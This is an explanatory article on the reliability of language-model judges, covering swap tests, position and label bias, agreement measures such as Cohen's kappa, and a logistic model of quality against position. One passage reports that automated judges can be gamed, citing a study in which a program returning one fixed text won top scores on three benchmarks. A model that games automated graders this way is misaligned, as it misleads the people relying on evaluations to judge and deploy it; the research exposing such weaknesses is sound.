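# The reliability of language-model judges: answer order, irrelevant changes and the manipulation of automated grades

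## What does it mean for a language model to grade an answer?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Their makers need to know whether a new version answers better than the old one, but most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, because a travel article or a piece of advice can be good in many ways. Since 2023, a common solution has been to have a second language model grade the answer. This is called "LLM-as-a-judge". The grading model is the judge, and the answer being graded, or the model that wrote it, is the candidate.

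*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) lists several things that now depend on language-model judges, including benchmark scores (a benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models), the choice of training data, the reward signals used in training and the decision to deploy a model. Yet a judge's grade can change when nothing relevant to it has changed. The simplest case is when the two answers being compared swap order.

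### One grading call

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that made grading by language models popular, includes a question about a customer at a bookshop who buys five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. Asked for the total, one candidate answered $115 and another answered $295. Both were wrong, as the correct total is $280.

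A program first copies the question and the two answers into an evaluation template, a fixed text with gaps for them. The template opens with instructions for the judge to be impartial, to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the order, length and names of the answers. The judge must write a short explanation, then finish with the letter A, B or C (for a tie) in double square brackets. The question and the answers follow the instructions, with lines of text marking where each answer starts and ends. The judge receives the instructions, question and answers as one continuous text.

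Next the judge writes its assessment. In the bookshop case, GPT-4 declared the second answer correct and listed the right subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same question without the candidates' answers, it got the correct total of $280. They concluded that the candidates' answers had misled it.

Finally, a program searches the judge's text for the bracketed letter, finds a B and records a win for the second candidate. It ignores the explanation. Sometimes the text contains no verdict. In one common set-up, which *JudgeBench* (2024) follows, the judge then gets one more chance to continue its text. Even current models sometimes fail to give a readable verdict. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran Gemini 3 Flash on 300 cases and could use only 245 for this reason.

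The output need not be a letter. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, a software package that runs several benchmarks with interchangeable judges, ask for two scores from 0 to 10 and convert them into a probability that answer B is the better one:

P(B better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (score of B − score of A)))

Scores of 9 for A and 10 for B give B a 57% probability of being preferred, while scores of 1 and 10 give it 94%. A narrow preference therefore counts for less than a clear one, which isn't possible when the judge answers only "A" or "B".

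### Three grading formats

The bookshop call was an instance of pairwise grading, in which the judge sees two answers and names the better one or a tie. In pointwise grading, the judge sees only one answer and scores it, for instance giving 8 out of 10 to a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. Reference-guided grading adds a model solution to either format, so a judge given the reference answer "$280" only has to notice that $115 and $295 don't match it. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten maths questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. With the plain template, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Instructing it to solve the problem first reduced that to 6, and giving it a reference solution, which GPT-4 had produced in a separate call, reduced it to 3.

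The number of comparisons in pairwise grading grows quickly with the number of candidates. Ten models form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so many leaderboards compare every candidate with one fixed reference model and rank by win rate, the share of comparisons won. Pointwise grading needs one call per answer, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may drift when someone replaces the judge. The two formats can also disagree. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4 but not prefer the first in a direct comparison. It may also prefer the first of three answers to the second and the second to the third without preferring the first to the third.

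### Why judges replaced human raters

Human graders are slow and cost money. Older automatic measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which is of little use when many different answers would be fine. A judge works in seconds and returns an explanation with its grade, though the bookshop case is a reason not to rely on the explanation. In JudgeArena's standard configuration, a thousand verdicts cost between $0.25 and $4.16, depending on the judge.

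The 2023 paper reassured people that language models could grade well. It compared GPT-4's verdicts on the answers of six models with about 3,000 votes from 58 raters, mostly graduate students, and reported agreement of over 80%, the same level as between humans. On first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with a human in 85% of cases, and two humans agreed with each other in 81%. Those figures exclude ties and pairs on which GPT-4 contradicted itself after the answers were swapped. When both are included, with the contradictory verdicts counted as ties, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% among humans.

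The comparison with humans holds either way. But agreement also depended heavily on which models were being compared, rising from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The models tested in 2023 ranged from LLaMA-13B, a small model without chat training, to GPT-4, so many of the choices were easy.

### Agreement beyond chance

There is a further problem with percentages of agreement. Suppose a human marks 100 answers and finds 90 correct and 10 wrong. A judge that passes every answer unread agrees with the human 90 times. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two graders, subtracts what such luck would produce:

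κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed share of agreement, and P_e is the share expected if both graders assigned labels independently at their usual rates. For the judge that passes everything, P_e = 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. All three judges below agree with the human in 90 cases out of 100.

| Judge | Human finds correct / wrong | Judge finds correct / wrong | Expected by chance | Kappa |
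|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every answer | 90 / 10 | 100 / 0 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Catches 4 of the 10 wrong answers, rejects 4 good ones | 90 / 10 | 92 / 8 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Makes 5 errors in each direction on a balanced set | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The gap is common in real data. A review of medical uses, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same dataset. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), thirteen models marked answers to trivia questions, a task on which humans hardly ever disagree. The small model Llama-3 8B agreed with the human raters well over 80% of the time, but reached only 0.59 on Scott's pi, a similar measure that the paper uses because kappa has known theoretical faults. Even judges with more than 90% raw agreement sometimes gave the model being graded a total score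 more than 10 points away from the human one.

Kappa can also mislead when one label is rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark on rule-breaking by coding software, has judges look for violations that rarely occur. Chance agreement is then close to 1, so a few disagreements push kappa to zero or below even though the judge and the humans nearly always agree. A low kappa on a lopsided dataset is therefore weak evidence against a judge, and it is easier to interpret alongside the raw agreement rate. Correlation is a poor substitute for either measure. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a judge that always scores 0.3 points too low. Its correlation with humans is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45. Such a judge could still rank models correctly even though its scores would be wrong.

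Using the 2023 paper's own figures for random agreement (50% without ties, 33% with them), we can convert its 85% agreement to a kappa of about 0.70 and its 66% to about 0.49. Lushtaku and colleagues tested 2026 judges against the votes of ordinary users on twenty much-compared recent models and found kappas between 0.11 and 0.17, not much above chance. This does not show that judges have got worse, because these models are strong and close together and the votes are noisy. When the researchers re-annotated 200 instructions themselves, they reached a kappa of only 0.2. (They write that the judges outperform this figure, but their table has none above 0.17.) The claim of human-level agreement applies to the models compared in 2023, and it needs a new test before anyone extends it to comparisons between today's leading models.

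### Three benchmarks

Three benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 turn up throughout the research on judges.

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up question, in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. GPT-4 gives every answer a score from 1 to 10, and a model's final score is the average over its 160 answers.

The version of AlpacaEval described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) has 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the candidate model's answer with one from a fixed reference model, with the two answers shown in random order. The benchmark reports a win rate and a length-controlled win rate, which is a statistical estimate of how often the candidate would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's.

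*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) presents Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 demanding prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models. For each prompt, a judge compares the candidate's answer with GPT-4's on a five-step scale, once in each order. The 1,000 verdicts yield a win rate with a confidence interval, and the evaluation costs about $20 per candidate.

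These designs change over time. According to *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), Arena-Hard 2.0 has 500 hard queries and 250 creative-writing tasks and uses different reference models from the earlier version, so win rates on the two versions are not comparable.

### When should a grade stay the same?

Let x be everything the judge receives, J(x) its verdict and t some change to x. The invariance requirement is this: if t leaves the quality of the answers under the stated criteria untouched, then

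J(t(x)) = J(x), after mapping the labels back to the answers.

The last clause is needed for pairwise grading because, after a swap, the letter A refers to the answer that used to be B. A consistent judge that first wrote A must now write B. If it writes A both times, it has picked a different answer each time, even though its output is identical. In the 2023 paper, GPT-4 did this with two lists of Japanese business customs, calling whichever list came first more detailed. A pointwise grade has no labels to map, so the score should stay the same.

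Swapping the order of two answers is an irrelevant change under all the usual templates, because none of their criteria gives credit for coming first. It is harder to say whether a change in formatting is irrelevant. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of automated tests for judges, includes a check in which only the layout of an answer changes and the score should stay the same. Ludwick and Hsiao object that this depends on what the judge is meant to measure. Layout has no bearing on whether a summary is faithful to its source, but it may well affect whether a letter looks professional. They are right, and the same applies to length. Additional relevant detail should lower a score for concision and may raise one for coverage. This makes the MT-Bench template awkward to apply, since the judge is supposed to reward level of detail but ignore length.

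Human preferences do not settle which changes should affect a grade either. AlpacaEval's developers at first left length and style uncontrolled because they had found similar preferences in people. Before counting a changed grade as an error, researchers therefore have to establish that the change to the input was irrelevant under the criteria in use. Weng and colleagues do this in their tests of judges that decide whether an AI system's actions broke a safety policy. They reword the policy without changing the actions, and three annotators check each rewording for shifts in, among other things, its scope, exceptions and burden of proof.

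Invariance alone is also too easy to achieve, since a judge that calls every comparison a tie meets the requirement. A useful test must therefore include changes that ought to move the grade. One of Ludwick and Hsiao's examples adds an insulting passage without profanity to a neutral paragraph about a neighbourhood programme. The toxicity score must not then fall by more than a small allowance for noise.

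That allowance is necessary because judges' verdicts vary at random. Weng and colleagues sent each judge the same text three times at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should choose its most probable next word, and measured how often two of the three verdicts disagreed. They subtracted this rate from the rate at which verdicts changed after a rewording. If 8% of verdicts change after the rewording and 3% change without it, the rewording accounts for 5 percentage points.

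Averaging over more calls reduces random variation but not systematic bias. A judge that favours the first answer will still favour it on the hundredth call, so this position bias has to be countered by varying the order of the answers. Deliberate manipulation differs from both because a person looks for a weakness in the judge and writes the submission to exploit it. AlpacaEval's preference for long answers started as a bias that people seemed to share, but developers could exploit it once there was a public leaderboard. Manipulation can go much further than making answers longer. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) obtained top scores on all three benchmarks they tested with a program that returned the same fixed text to every question.

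## How is sensitivity to answer order measured?

The standard check on a pairwise judge is the swap test. A researcher gives the judge a question with two answers, X and Y, in an evaluation template that puts X first. The researcher then calls the judge again with Y first and nothing else changed. A program works out which answer each verdict's letter refers to and compares the two verdicts. Repeating the test over many pairs produces a few rates.

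| Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | Same winner |
| Y | Y | Same winner |
| Tie | Tie | Same verdict |
| X | Y | First place wins both times |
| Y | X | Second place wins both times |
| Tie | X or Y (or the reverse) | Partial change |

Consistency is the share of answer pairs that get the same verdict in both orders. The flip rate is the share whose verdict changes, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, call the "conflict rate". Papers differ on how to count a win that turns into a tie. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) counts any change of verdict as an inconsistency, including a win that turns into a tie. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) counts a flip only when the preferred answer changes. If 8 pairs in 100 change their winner and another 12 move between a win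 and a tie, the flip rate is 20% under the first rule and 8% under the second.

The first-shown pick rate is the share of non-tie verdicts that favor the answer shown first. A swap test shows each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge that ignores order scores exactly 50%, even if one answer in every pair is better than the other. If each pair is shown in only one order, a high rate could just mean that the better answers happened to come first.

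### The first demonstrations

Wang and colleagues ran the swap test on 80 questions, comparing Vicuna-13B, an open chat model built on LLaMA, with ChatGPT and the weaker Alpaca-13B. The judge scored both answers from 1 to 10 in a single call at temperature zero, and the answer with the higher score won.

| Judge | Vicuna-13B's opponent | Vicuna wins when first | Vicuna wins when second | Conflicting verdicts |
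|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 (82.5%) |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 42 of 80 (52.5%) |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 (46.3%) |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 (5.0%) |

With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 2 questions when its answer appeared first and on 66 when it appeared second. This happened even though the prompt template included an instruction to ensure that the order of the answers did not affect the judgement. Running the comparison in only one order could have produced a clear victory for either model, depending on the order chosen.

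To check the verdicts, three of the researchers labelled the 80 ChatGPT–Vicuna pairs by hand. With the ordinary template and randomised answer order, ChatGPT agreed with the majority of the three on 44.4% of questions, with a kappa of 0.06. GPT-4 agreed on 52.7%, with a kappa of 0.24. The individual annotators averaged a kappa of 0.54, but that figure is inflated because each annotator's vote helped to form the majority.

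In GPT-4's two rows, the judge and the template are the same, but the conflict rate falls from 46.3% to 5.0% when the opponent is weaker. Wang and colleagues also sorted the pairs by the gap between the two scores, and found that GPT-4's verdicts were unstable when the gap was one point or less and fairly stable when it was three or more. A small scoring bonus for the answer shown first would produce this pattern, because a one-point bonus overturns a lead of half a point but not a lead of three. A flip rate therefore depends on how close the answers are as well as on the judge, so flip rates from different sets of answers are hard to compare.

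If the judge gives scores, researchers can avoid part of this problem by measuring how far the scores move. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports the mean absolute difference and the mean squared difference between the judgements from the two orders. Both measures include shifts that leave the winner unchanged. A single ten-point shift adds as much to the absolute measure as ten one-point shifts, but ten times as much to the squared measure.

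### A test with near-equal answers

Zheng and colleagues made the swap test difficult by using pairs of similar answers. They asked GPT-3.5 each first-turn question in MT-Bench twice, at a temperature of 0.7, which produced 80 pairs. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Consistent | Favours first place | Favours second place | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
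| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

These figures are close to a worst case because, according to the paper, even a human could not always tell the two answers apart, and a tie would often have been the right verdict. (The judges did return ties when the two answers were identical word for word.) When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of other models, its consistency was 67.5% against Claude-v1, 73.8% against Vicuna-13B and 98.8% against the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Consistency also varied by subject. It was 36% on humanities questions, 42% on writing, and 86% on maths and coding.

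Zheng and colleagues also varied the prompt template. Asking the judge to score both answers instead of picking a winner raised GPT-3.5's consistency from 46.2% to 55.0% but lowered GPT-4's from 65.0% to 51.2%. A shorter template that omitted the warning about position bias and the request for an explanation lowered GPT-4's consistency only to 62.5%. This fits Wang and colleagues' experience that telling a judge to ignore order has little effect.

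Another variant gave the two assistants different names. In an ordinary swap test, "Assistant A" is always the first answer, so the test can't distinguish a preference for the name from a preference for the position. With the new names, Claude-v1's consistency rose from 23.8% to 56.2%, and the model favoured the second answer more often than the first (28.7% against 11.2%). Much of its apparent preference for the first answer had been a preference for the name "Assistant A". GPT-4's results hardly changed.

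The direction of the preference isn't fixed for a given model either. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT, a version of GPT-3.5, strongly favoured the answer shown second, while Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the one shown first. The two studies used different templates and answers, and either could explain the opposite results.

### No net preference, but unstable verdicts

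A judge can favour first place on some pairs and second place on others. Leaving ties aside, let F₁ be the share of pairs on which first place wins both times, and F₂ the share on which second place wins both times. Then

flip rate = F₁ + F₂

first-shown pick rate = 1/2 + (F₁ − F₂)/2

The second formula holds because a consistent pair adds one win for the first position and one for the second, whereas a pair in F₁ adds two for the first. The four imaginary judges below show how much the two rates can differ.

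| First place wins both times | Second place wins both times | Flip rate | First-shown pick rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 55% |
| 40% | 0% | 40% | 70% |

The judge in the second row favors neither position overall, but it changes its verdict on two pairs in five when the answers are swapped. On pick rate alone, it would look better than the judge in the third row, which changes its verdict on only one pair in ten.

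In Wang and colleagues' data, GPT-4 gave Vicuna 74 wins over Alpaca in each order, so the win rates were identical even though 4 verdicts conflicted. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with ChatGPT, Vicuna won 41 times when its answer came first and 19 times when it came second, a difference of 22 wins, but 37 verdicts conflicted. The other 15 conflicts either cancelled out or were changes between a tie and a loss, which do not affect the win rate.

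Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, prove a general version of this result for multiple-choice tests in which every option appears equally often in every place. For two options, it reduces to

|pick rate − 0.5| = flip rate × |g − 0.5|

where g is the share of picks on the changing pairs that go to first place. The net preference is thus a product of how often verdicts change and how lopsided the changes are. Two models can have the same net preference because one changes its answers often with a slight lean and the other changes them rarely with a strong one. The identity is pure arithmetic and therefore carries over to judges. It also implies that the net preference can never exceed half the flip rate, so a low flip rate rules out a strong preference while a pick rate of 50% does not rule out a high flip rate.

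### How much would change without a swap?

A swap test needs a baseline of repeated identical calls, like the one Weng and colleagues used for their reworded policies. Suppose answer order has no effect on a judge, which picks X with a probability of 70% on each call. Two calls then disagree with a probability of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, so a swap test would show a flip rate of 42% even though the swap had no effect.

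If the judge picks X with probability p₁ when X comes first and p₂ when X comes second, and the calls are independent and have no ties, the rates are as follows:

disagreement after a swap = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

average disagreement on repeats = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)

difference = (p₁ − p₂)²

Subtracting the baseline from the flip rate is a good way to establish that order matters, because the difference is zero only when order has no effect. However, the difference understates the size of the effect. If moving X from first to second place lowers its chance of winning from 90% to 50%, swapping the answers produces 50% disagreement, and repeating the comparison in the same order produces 34%, averaged over the two orders. The flip rate exceeds its baseline by 16 points, although X's chance of winning has dropped by 40.

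*A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024) ran every judge six times on each batch of comparisons, three times in each order. About 4% of the judgements were inconsistent across identical runs, which gives a baseline for random variation. When the order changed, 17% of the judgements changed, even though the judges were instructed to avoid position bias. Random variation can explain only a small part of that 17%.

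Results are hard to interpret when a study mixes verdict changes caused by answer order with those caused by random variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses "flip rate" for the share of 50 repeated trials that depart from the majority verdict, and reports an average of 13.6% for two small OpenAI models. The paper defines consistency with the order held fixed, but its protocol randomised the order across trials, so the 13.6% can't be read as pure noise. Under this protocol, a deterministic judge that always chose whichever answer came first would split its votes about evenly between the two answers and have a flip rate of nearly 50%.

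That same judge would look perfectly repeatable if the order were fixed. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a real judge that came close to this: Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from 2025. Its test–retest reliability, which measures how well a judge agrees with itself over repeated runs, was 0.992 on MT-Bench. But the rate at which it picked the first answer was 19 percentage points away from 50%, the largest gap among their 21 judges.

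### Swaps and repeats in one study

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Judging the Judges*, which shares its title with the unrelated trivia study by Thakur and colleagues. They tested 15 judges on 22 tasks from two benchmarks. On MT-Bench, the judges compared the answers of 30 models with those of Vicuna-13B. On DevBench, a software-design benchmark, they compared the work of ten models with a human's. The published abstract gives the total as over 150,000 evaluations, while the main text gives it as more than 100,000. The larger number fits if it includes seven further judges from an appendix.

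The study has three measures. One, repetition stability, is the share of identical trials that return the most common verdict, averaged over all queries. With three trials, a query scores 1 if all three agree and 0.67 if they split two to one. Another, position consistency, is the share of answer pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders.

Preference fairness describes the direction of the inconsistent verdicts, from −1 (every pair inconsistent, always in favour of first place) to +1 (the same for second place). Shi and colleagues build it from the number of inconsistent pairs that favour first place, p, and the number that favour second place, r. They multiply each count by its share of all the inconsistent pairs and take the difference:

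r × r/(r + p) − p × p/(r + p) = r − p

The left-hand side, which the paper presents as an improvement on simple counting, simplifies to the difference between the two counts. Rescaled to run from −1 to +1, the score is that difference divided by the number of pairs. A score of 0 therefore has the same weakness as a pick rate of 50%, because a judge can score 0 by being inconsistent equally often in both directions. As Ok and colleagues point out, the score already combines the flip rate with the lean.

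| Judge | MT-Bench: stability | Consistency | Fairness | DevBench: stability | Consistency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.99 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.76 | −0.02 |
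| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

These judges are all old now, so the patterns in their results are more useful than the scores themselves. GPT-4 had almost no net preference for either position on MT-Bench, yet it changed 18% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped, favouring whichever came first in roughly 8% of cases and whichever came second in 10%. Claude 3 Haiku was inconsistent on 43% of pairs on MT-Bench and 77% on DevBench, where nearly all the changes favoured the second answer. Testing a judge on one kind of task therefore does not establish how it will behave on another.

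Shi and colleagues conclude from the high stability scores that position bias in capable judges is not the product of random variation. That is right on the whole, but the scores make the noise look smaller than it is. A stability of 0.96 over three trials means that about one query in eight had a dissenting vote, so two single calls would disagree about 8% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed 18% of its MT-Bench verdicts after a swap, and noise could account for nearly half of that. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the same stability, the figure after a swap was 30%. (The stability trials ran at temperature 1. If the main runs used a lower setting, noise would explain less.)

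Unreadable verdicts can badly distort these measures. Gemini 1.5 Flash had a consistency of 0.92 on DevBench, the highest of the 15 judges, but 96% of its outputs were errors, so the paper rightly discards the result. Ties are another complication, because the main text reports that judges could declare a tie only on DevBench, while an appendix reports that they could do so only on MT-Bench.

The study also found that the length of the question and answers had little influence on position bias, while the judge, the task and the gap in quality between the answers mattered much more. The evidence on the quality gap is partly circular, because Shi and colleagues derive the gap from the judge's own win rates and count an inconsistent pair as a tie. A model whose every comparison was inconsistent would therefore have a win rate of 50% and a quality gap of zero. The effect of the quality gap is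 still credible, because Wang and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues also found it by changing the opponent.

### Three or more answers

Three answers can appear in six orders and five answers in 120, so testing every order soon requires too many judgments. Shi and colleagues used only as many orders as there were answers, with each answer appearing once in each position. A judge counted as consistent only if it chose the same answer in all of them. On MT-Bench, going from two answers to three lowered consistency from 0.76 to 0.68 for GPT-4o, from 0.82 to 0.67 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0.70 to 0.34 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

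Part of this drop comes from the measure itself. A judge that picked at random would agree with itself half the time on two answers in two orders, but only one time in nine on three answers in three orders. Preference fairness is also harder to interpret with three answers, because Shi and colleagues treat every place after the first as "later", so two of the three places count towards a preference for later answers. A flip rate from a few orders is a minimum, because, as Ok and colleagues note, an answer that stays the same under every rotation of the options may still change under some other order.

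### Consistency and correctness

None of these measures requires anyone to know which answer is better. The swap test is therefore easy to run, but a perfectly consistent judge can still choose the worse answer every time. Zheng and colleagues warned of this for maths and coding, where judges were most consistent but still made many mistakes.

*Will the Judge Flip?* compares order stability with accuracy on JudgeBench, whose pairs have a known correct answer. For the four judges it tested, the verdict from the original order was correct on 60–69% of the pairs where the verdict stayed the same after a swap, and on 47–51% of the pairs where it changed. The second range has to be near 50%, because a judge that picks X in one order and Y in the other is right exactly once. A flip therefore shows that the judge's verdict on that pair is no better than chance. Stability is less informative, because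 31–40% of the stable verdicts were wrong.

Some benchmarks combine accuracy and consistency in a single score. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) uses "consistent accuracy", which credits a judge only if it picks the better answer in both orders. Suppose a judge changes its choice on 30% of pairs when the order is swapped, and is right on 65% of the rest. Its ordinary accuracy is 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 50%, or 60.5%, but its consistent accuracy is only 45.5%. A judge that guesses at random on every call gets 50% ordinary accuracy and 25% consistent accuracy, while the consistent accuracy of a judge that always picks the first answer is zero.

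## Why does the order of answers affect a verdict?

Swapping the order of two answers changes a judge's verdict mostly when the answers are similar in quality. A simple statistical model explains why. It also separates how well a judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones and how strongly it favors a particular position, which a flip rate combines.

### Quality against place

Suppose that the probability of picking the answer shown first is

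P(first) = σ(βΔ + γ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 giving 50%. Δ is the quality of the first answer minus that of the second, β is the judge's sensitivity to quality, and γ is its bias toward the first position. A negative γ means the judge is biased toward the second position. JudgeArena's formula for turning scores into probabilities is a special case with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.

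Suppose answer X is better than answer Y by a gap of d. With X first, Δ is d, and X wins with probability σ(βd + γ). With Y first, Δ is −d, and X wins with probability σ(βd − γ). A judge that always gives its more likely verdict picks the first answer in both orders only if γ + βd and γ − βd are both positive, so γ must exceed βd. It picks the second answer in both orders only if both sums are negative, so γ must be below −βd. Swapping the order therefore changes which answer the judge prefers exactly when |βΔ| is smaller than |γ|.

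With β = 1 and γ = 0.8, the model gives these figures:

| Quality gap | Better answer wins when first | Better answer wins when second | Does the likelier verdict flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (either answer) | 69% | 31% | Yes |
| 0.3 | 75% | 38% | Yes |
| 0.8 | 83% | 50% | Borderline |
| 2 | 94% | 77% | No |
| 4 | 99% | 96% | No |

A judge that draws its verdict at random from these probabilities will sometimes reverse it even when the gap is wide. At a gap of 2, two calls disagree 26% of the time when the answers are swapped between them and 23% of the time when they aren't, so order accounts for very little of the disagreement. At a gap of 0.3, the figures are 56% and 42%.

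The flip condition depends on the ratio of γ to β. A new judge can therefore flip its verdict less often than an old one because it distinguishes quality better, even if its bias toward the first answer is just as strong. The two judges would behave alike on two equally good answers.

### Does the model fit?

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts were least stable when its two scores were close, as the model predicts. This isn't an independent test, because the gap was calculated from GPT-4's own scores, which already included any bonus for first place. A better test changes the difficulty of the choice without relying on the judge's scores.

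Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino tested the effect of answer order in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (2025), using 7,609 questions from an Italian reading test. Gemini 2 wrote a plausible wrong answer to each question, and five models then chose between the right and the wrong answer in both orders. In the easy version, the models also received the passage containing the answer. A harder version left the passage out. In the hardest version, both answers were wrong and unrelated to the question. The researchers also used two sets of human preferences. WebGPT supplied 14,346 pairs of long answers that people had rated differently. Winning Arguments supplied 807 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and one reply in each pair had succeeded.

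We can estimate both forces from the accuracy with the better answer first (a₁) and second (a₂):

βd = [logit(a₁) + logit(a₂)] / 2

γ = [logit(a₁) − logit(a₂)] / 2

where logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)). The estimates are rough because they treat all the pairs in a set as having the same quality gap. The table applies them to Gemma 3 12B, which gave almost no unreadable answers.

| Task | Accuracy, better answer first | Accuracy, better answer second | βd | γ |
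|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian questions with passage | 91.8% | 90.7% | 2.35 | 0.07 |
| Italian questions without passage | 69.5% | 66.2% | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Two unrelated answers | 41.1% | 59.0% | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| WebGPT | 73.6% | 56.3% | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Winning Arguments | 30.2% | 82.3% | 0.35 | −1.19 |

(With two unrelated answers neither is better, so the accuracies in that row just track an arbitrarily chosen one.)

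The top two rows fit the model very well. Removing the passage cut the quality signal by two thirds and left γ unchanged, so the same small pull had three times the effect on accuracy. The other language models fit less neatly, because the estimate of γ changes between the same two tasks, from 0.12 to −0.17 for Gemini 2 and from 0.07 to −0.30 for Phi-4. A change in the prompt may have contributed, since the version without the passage instructed the models to choose an answer even if they thought neither was correct.

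The lower rows show that a judge does not have a single fixed γ. Four of the five models favoured the first answer on WebGPT, and all five strongly favoured the second on Winning Arguments. Labruna and colleagues suggest that the models learned this latter preference from online debates, in which the stronger argument often comes second because it rebuts the weaker one. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also describe the bias as growing exponentially with uncertainty, but three levels of uncertainty are too few to establish that. Since γ depends on the judge, the template and the task, anyone who estimates it to correct for the bias has to estimate it again when the task changes.

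### The place or the name?

Because the first answer is usually also "Assistant A", the estimate of γ may include a preference for the name. To separate name from place, add a term λ for the pull of the label:

P(first) = σ(βΔ + γ + λ)

An ordinary swap test measures only γ + λ, the sum of the position and label effects. If the researcher labels the first answer B and the second A, the measured preference for the first answer becomes γ − λ. The researcher can then calculate γ and λ from the two results.

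The renaming experiment of Zheng and colleagues was a simpler version of this. With the usual names, Claude-v1 chose the first answer both times more often than it chose the second both times, by 75 percentage points. With the new names, the second answer led by 17.5 points. In the formula, λ was therefore large and positive and γ slightly negative, provided that Claude-v1 had no preference between the new names themselves. GPT-3.5 changed less. It chose the first answer both times on 50.0% of pairs with the usual names and 38.8% with the new ones.

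Labels also matter in multiple-choice tests. Labruna and colleagues report that Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2024), attributed most inconsistencies to the option letters and only a minor part to the options' positions. Labruna and colleagues argue that position becomes important once the choice is uncertain. Their Italian questions can't settle this because the first answer was always labelled A, so the effects of letter and position can't be separated.

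### How order enters the computation

Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias came from the training data or from the left-to-right design of language models, and left the matter to later research.

Current language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In every layer, attention updates each token with a weighted average of information from other tokens, with weights that add up to 1. The model predicts the next word from the final representation of the last token, so the answers can affect the verdict only through these averages.

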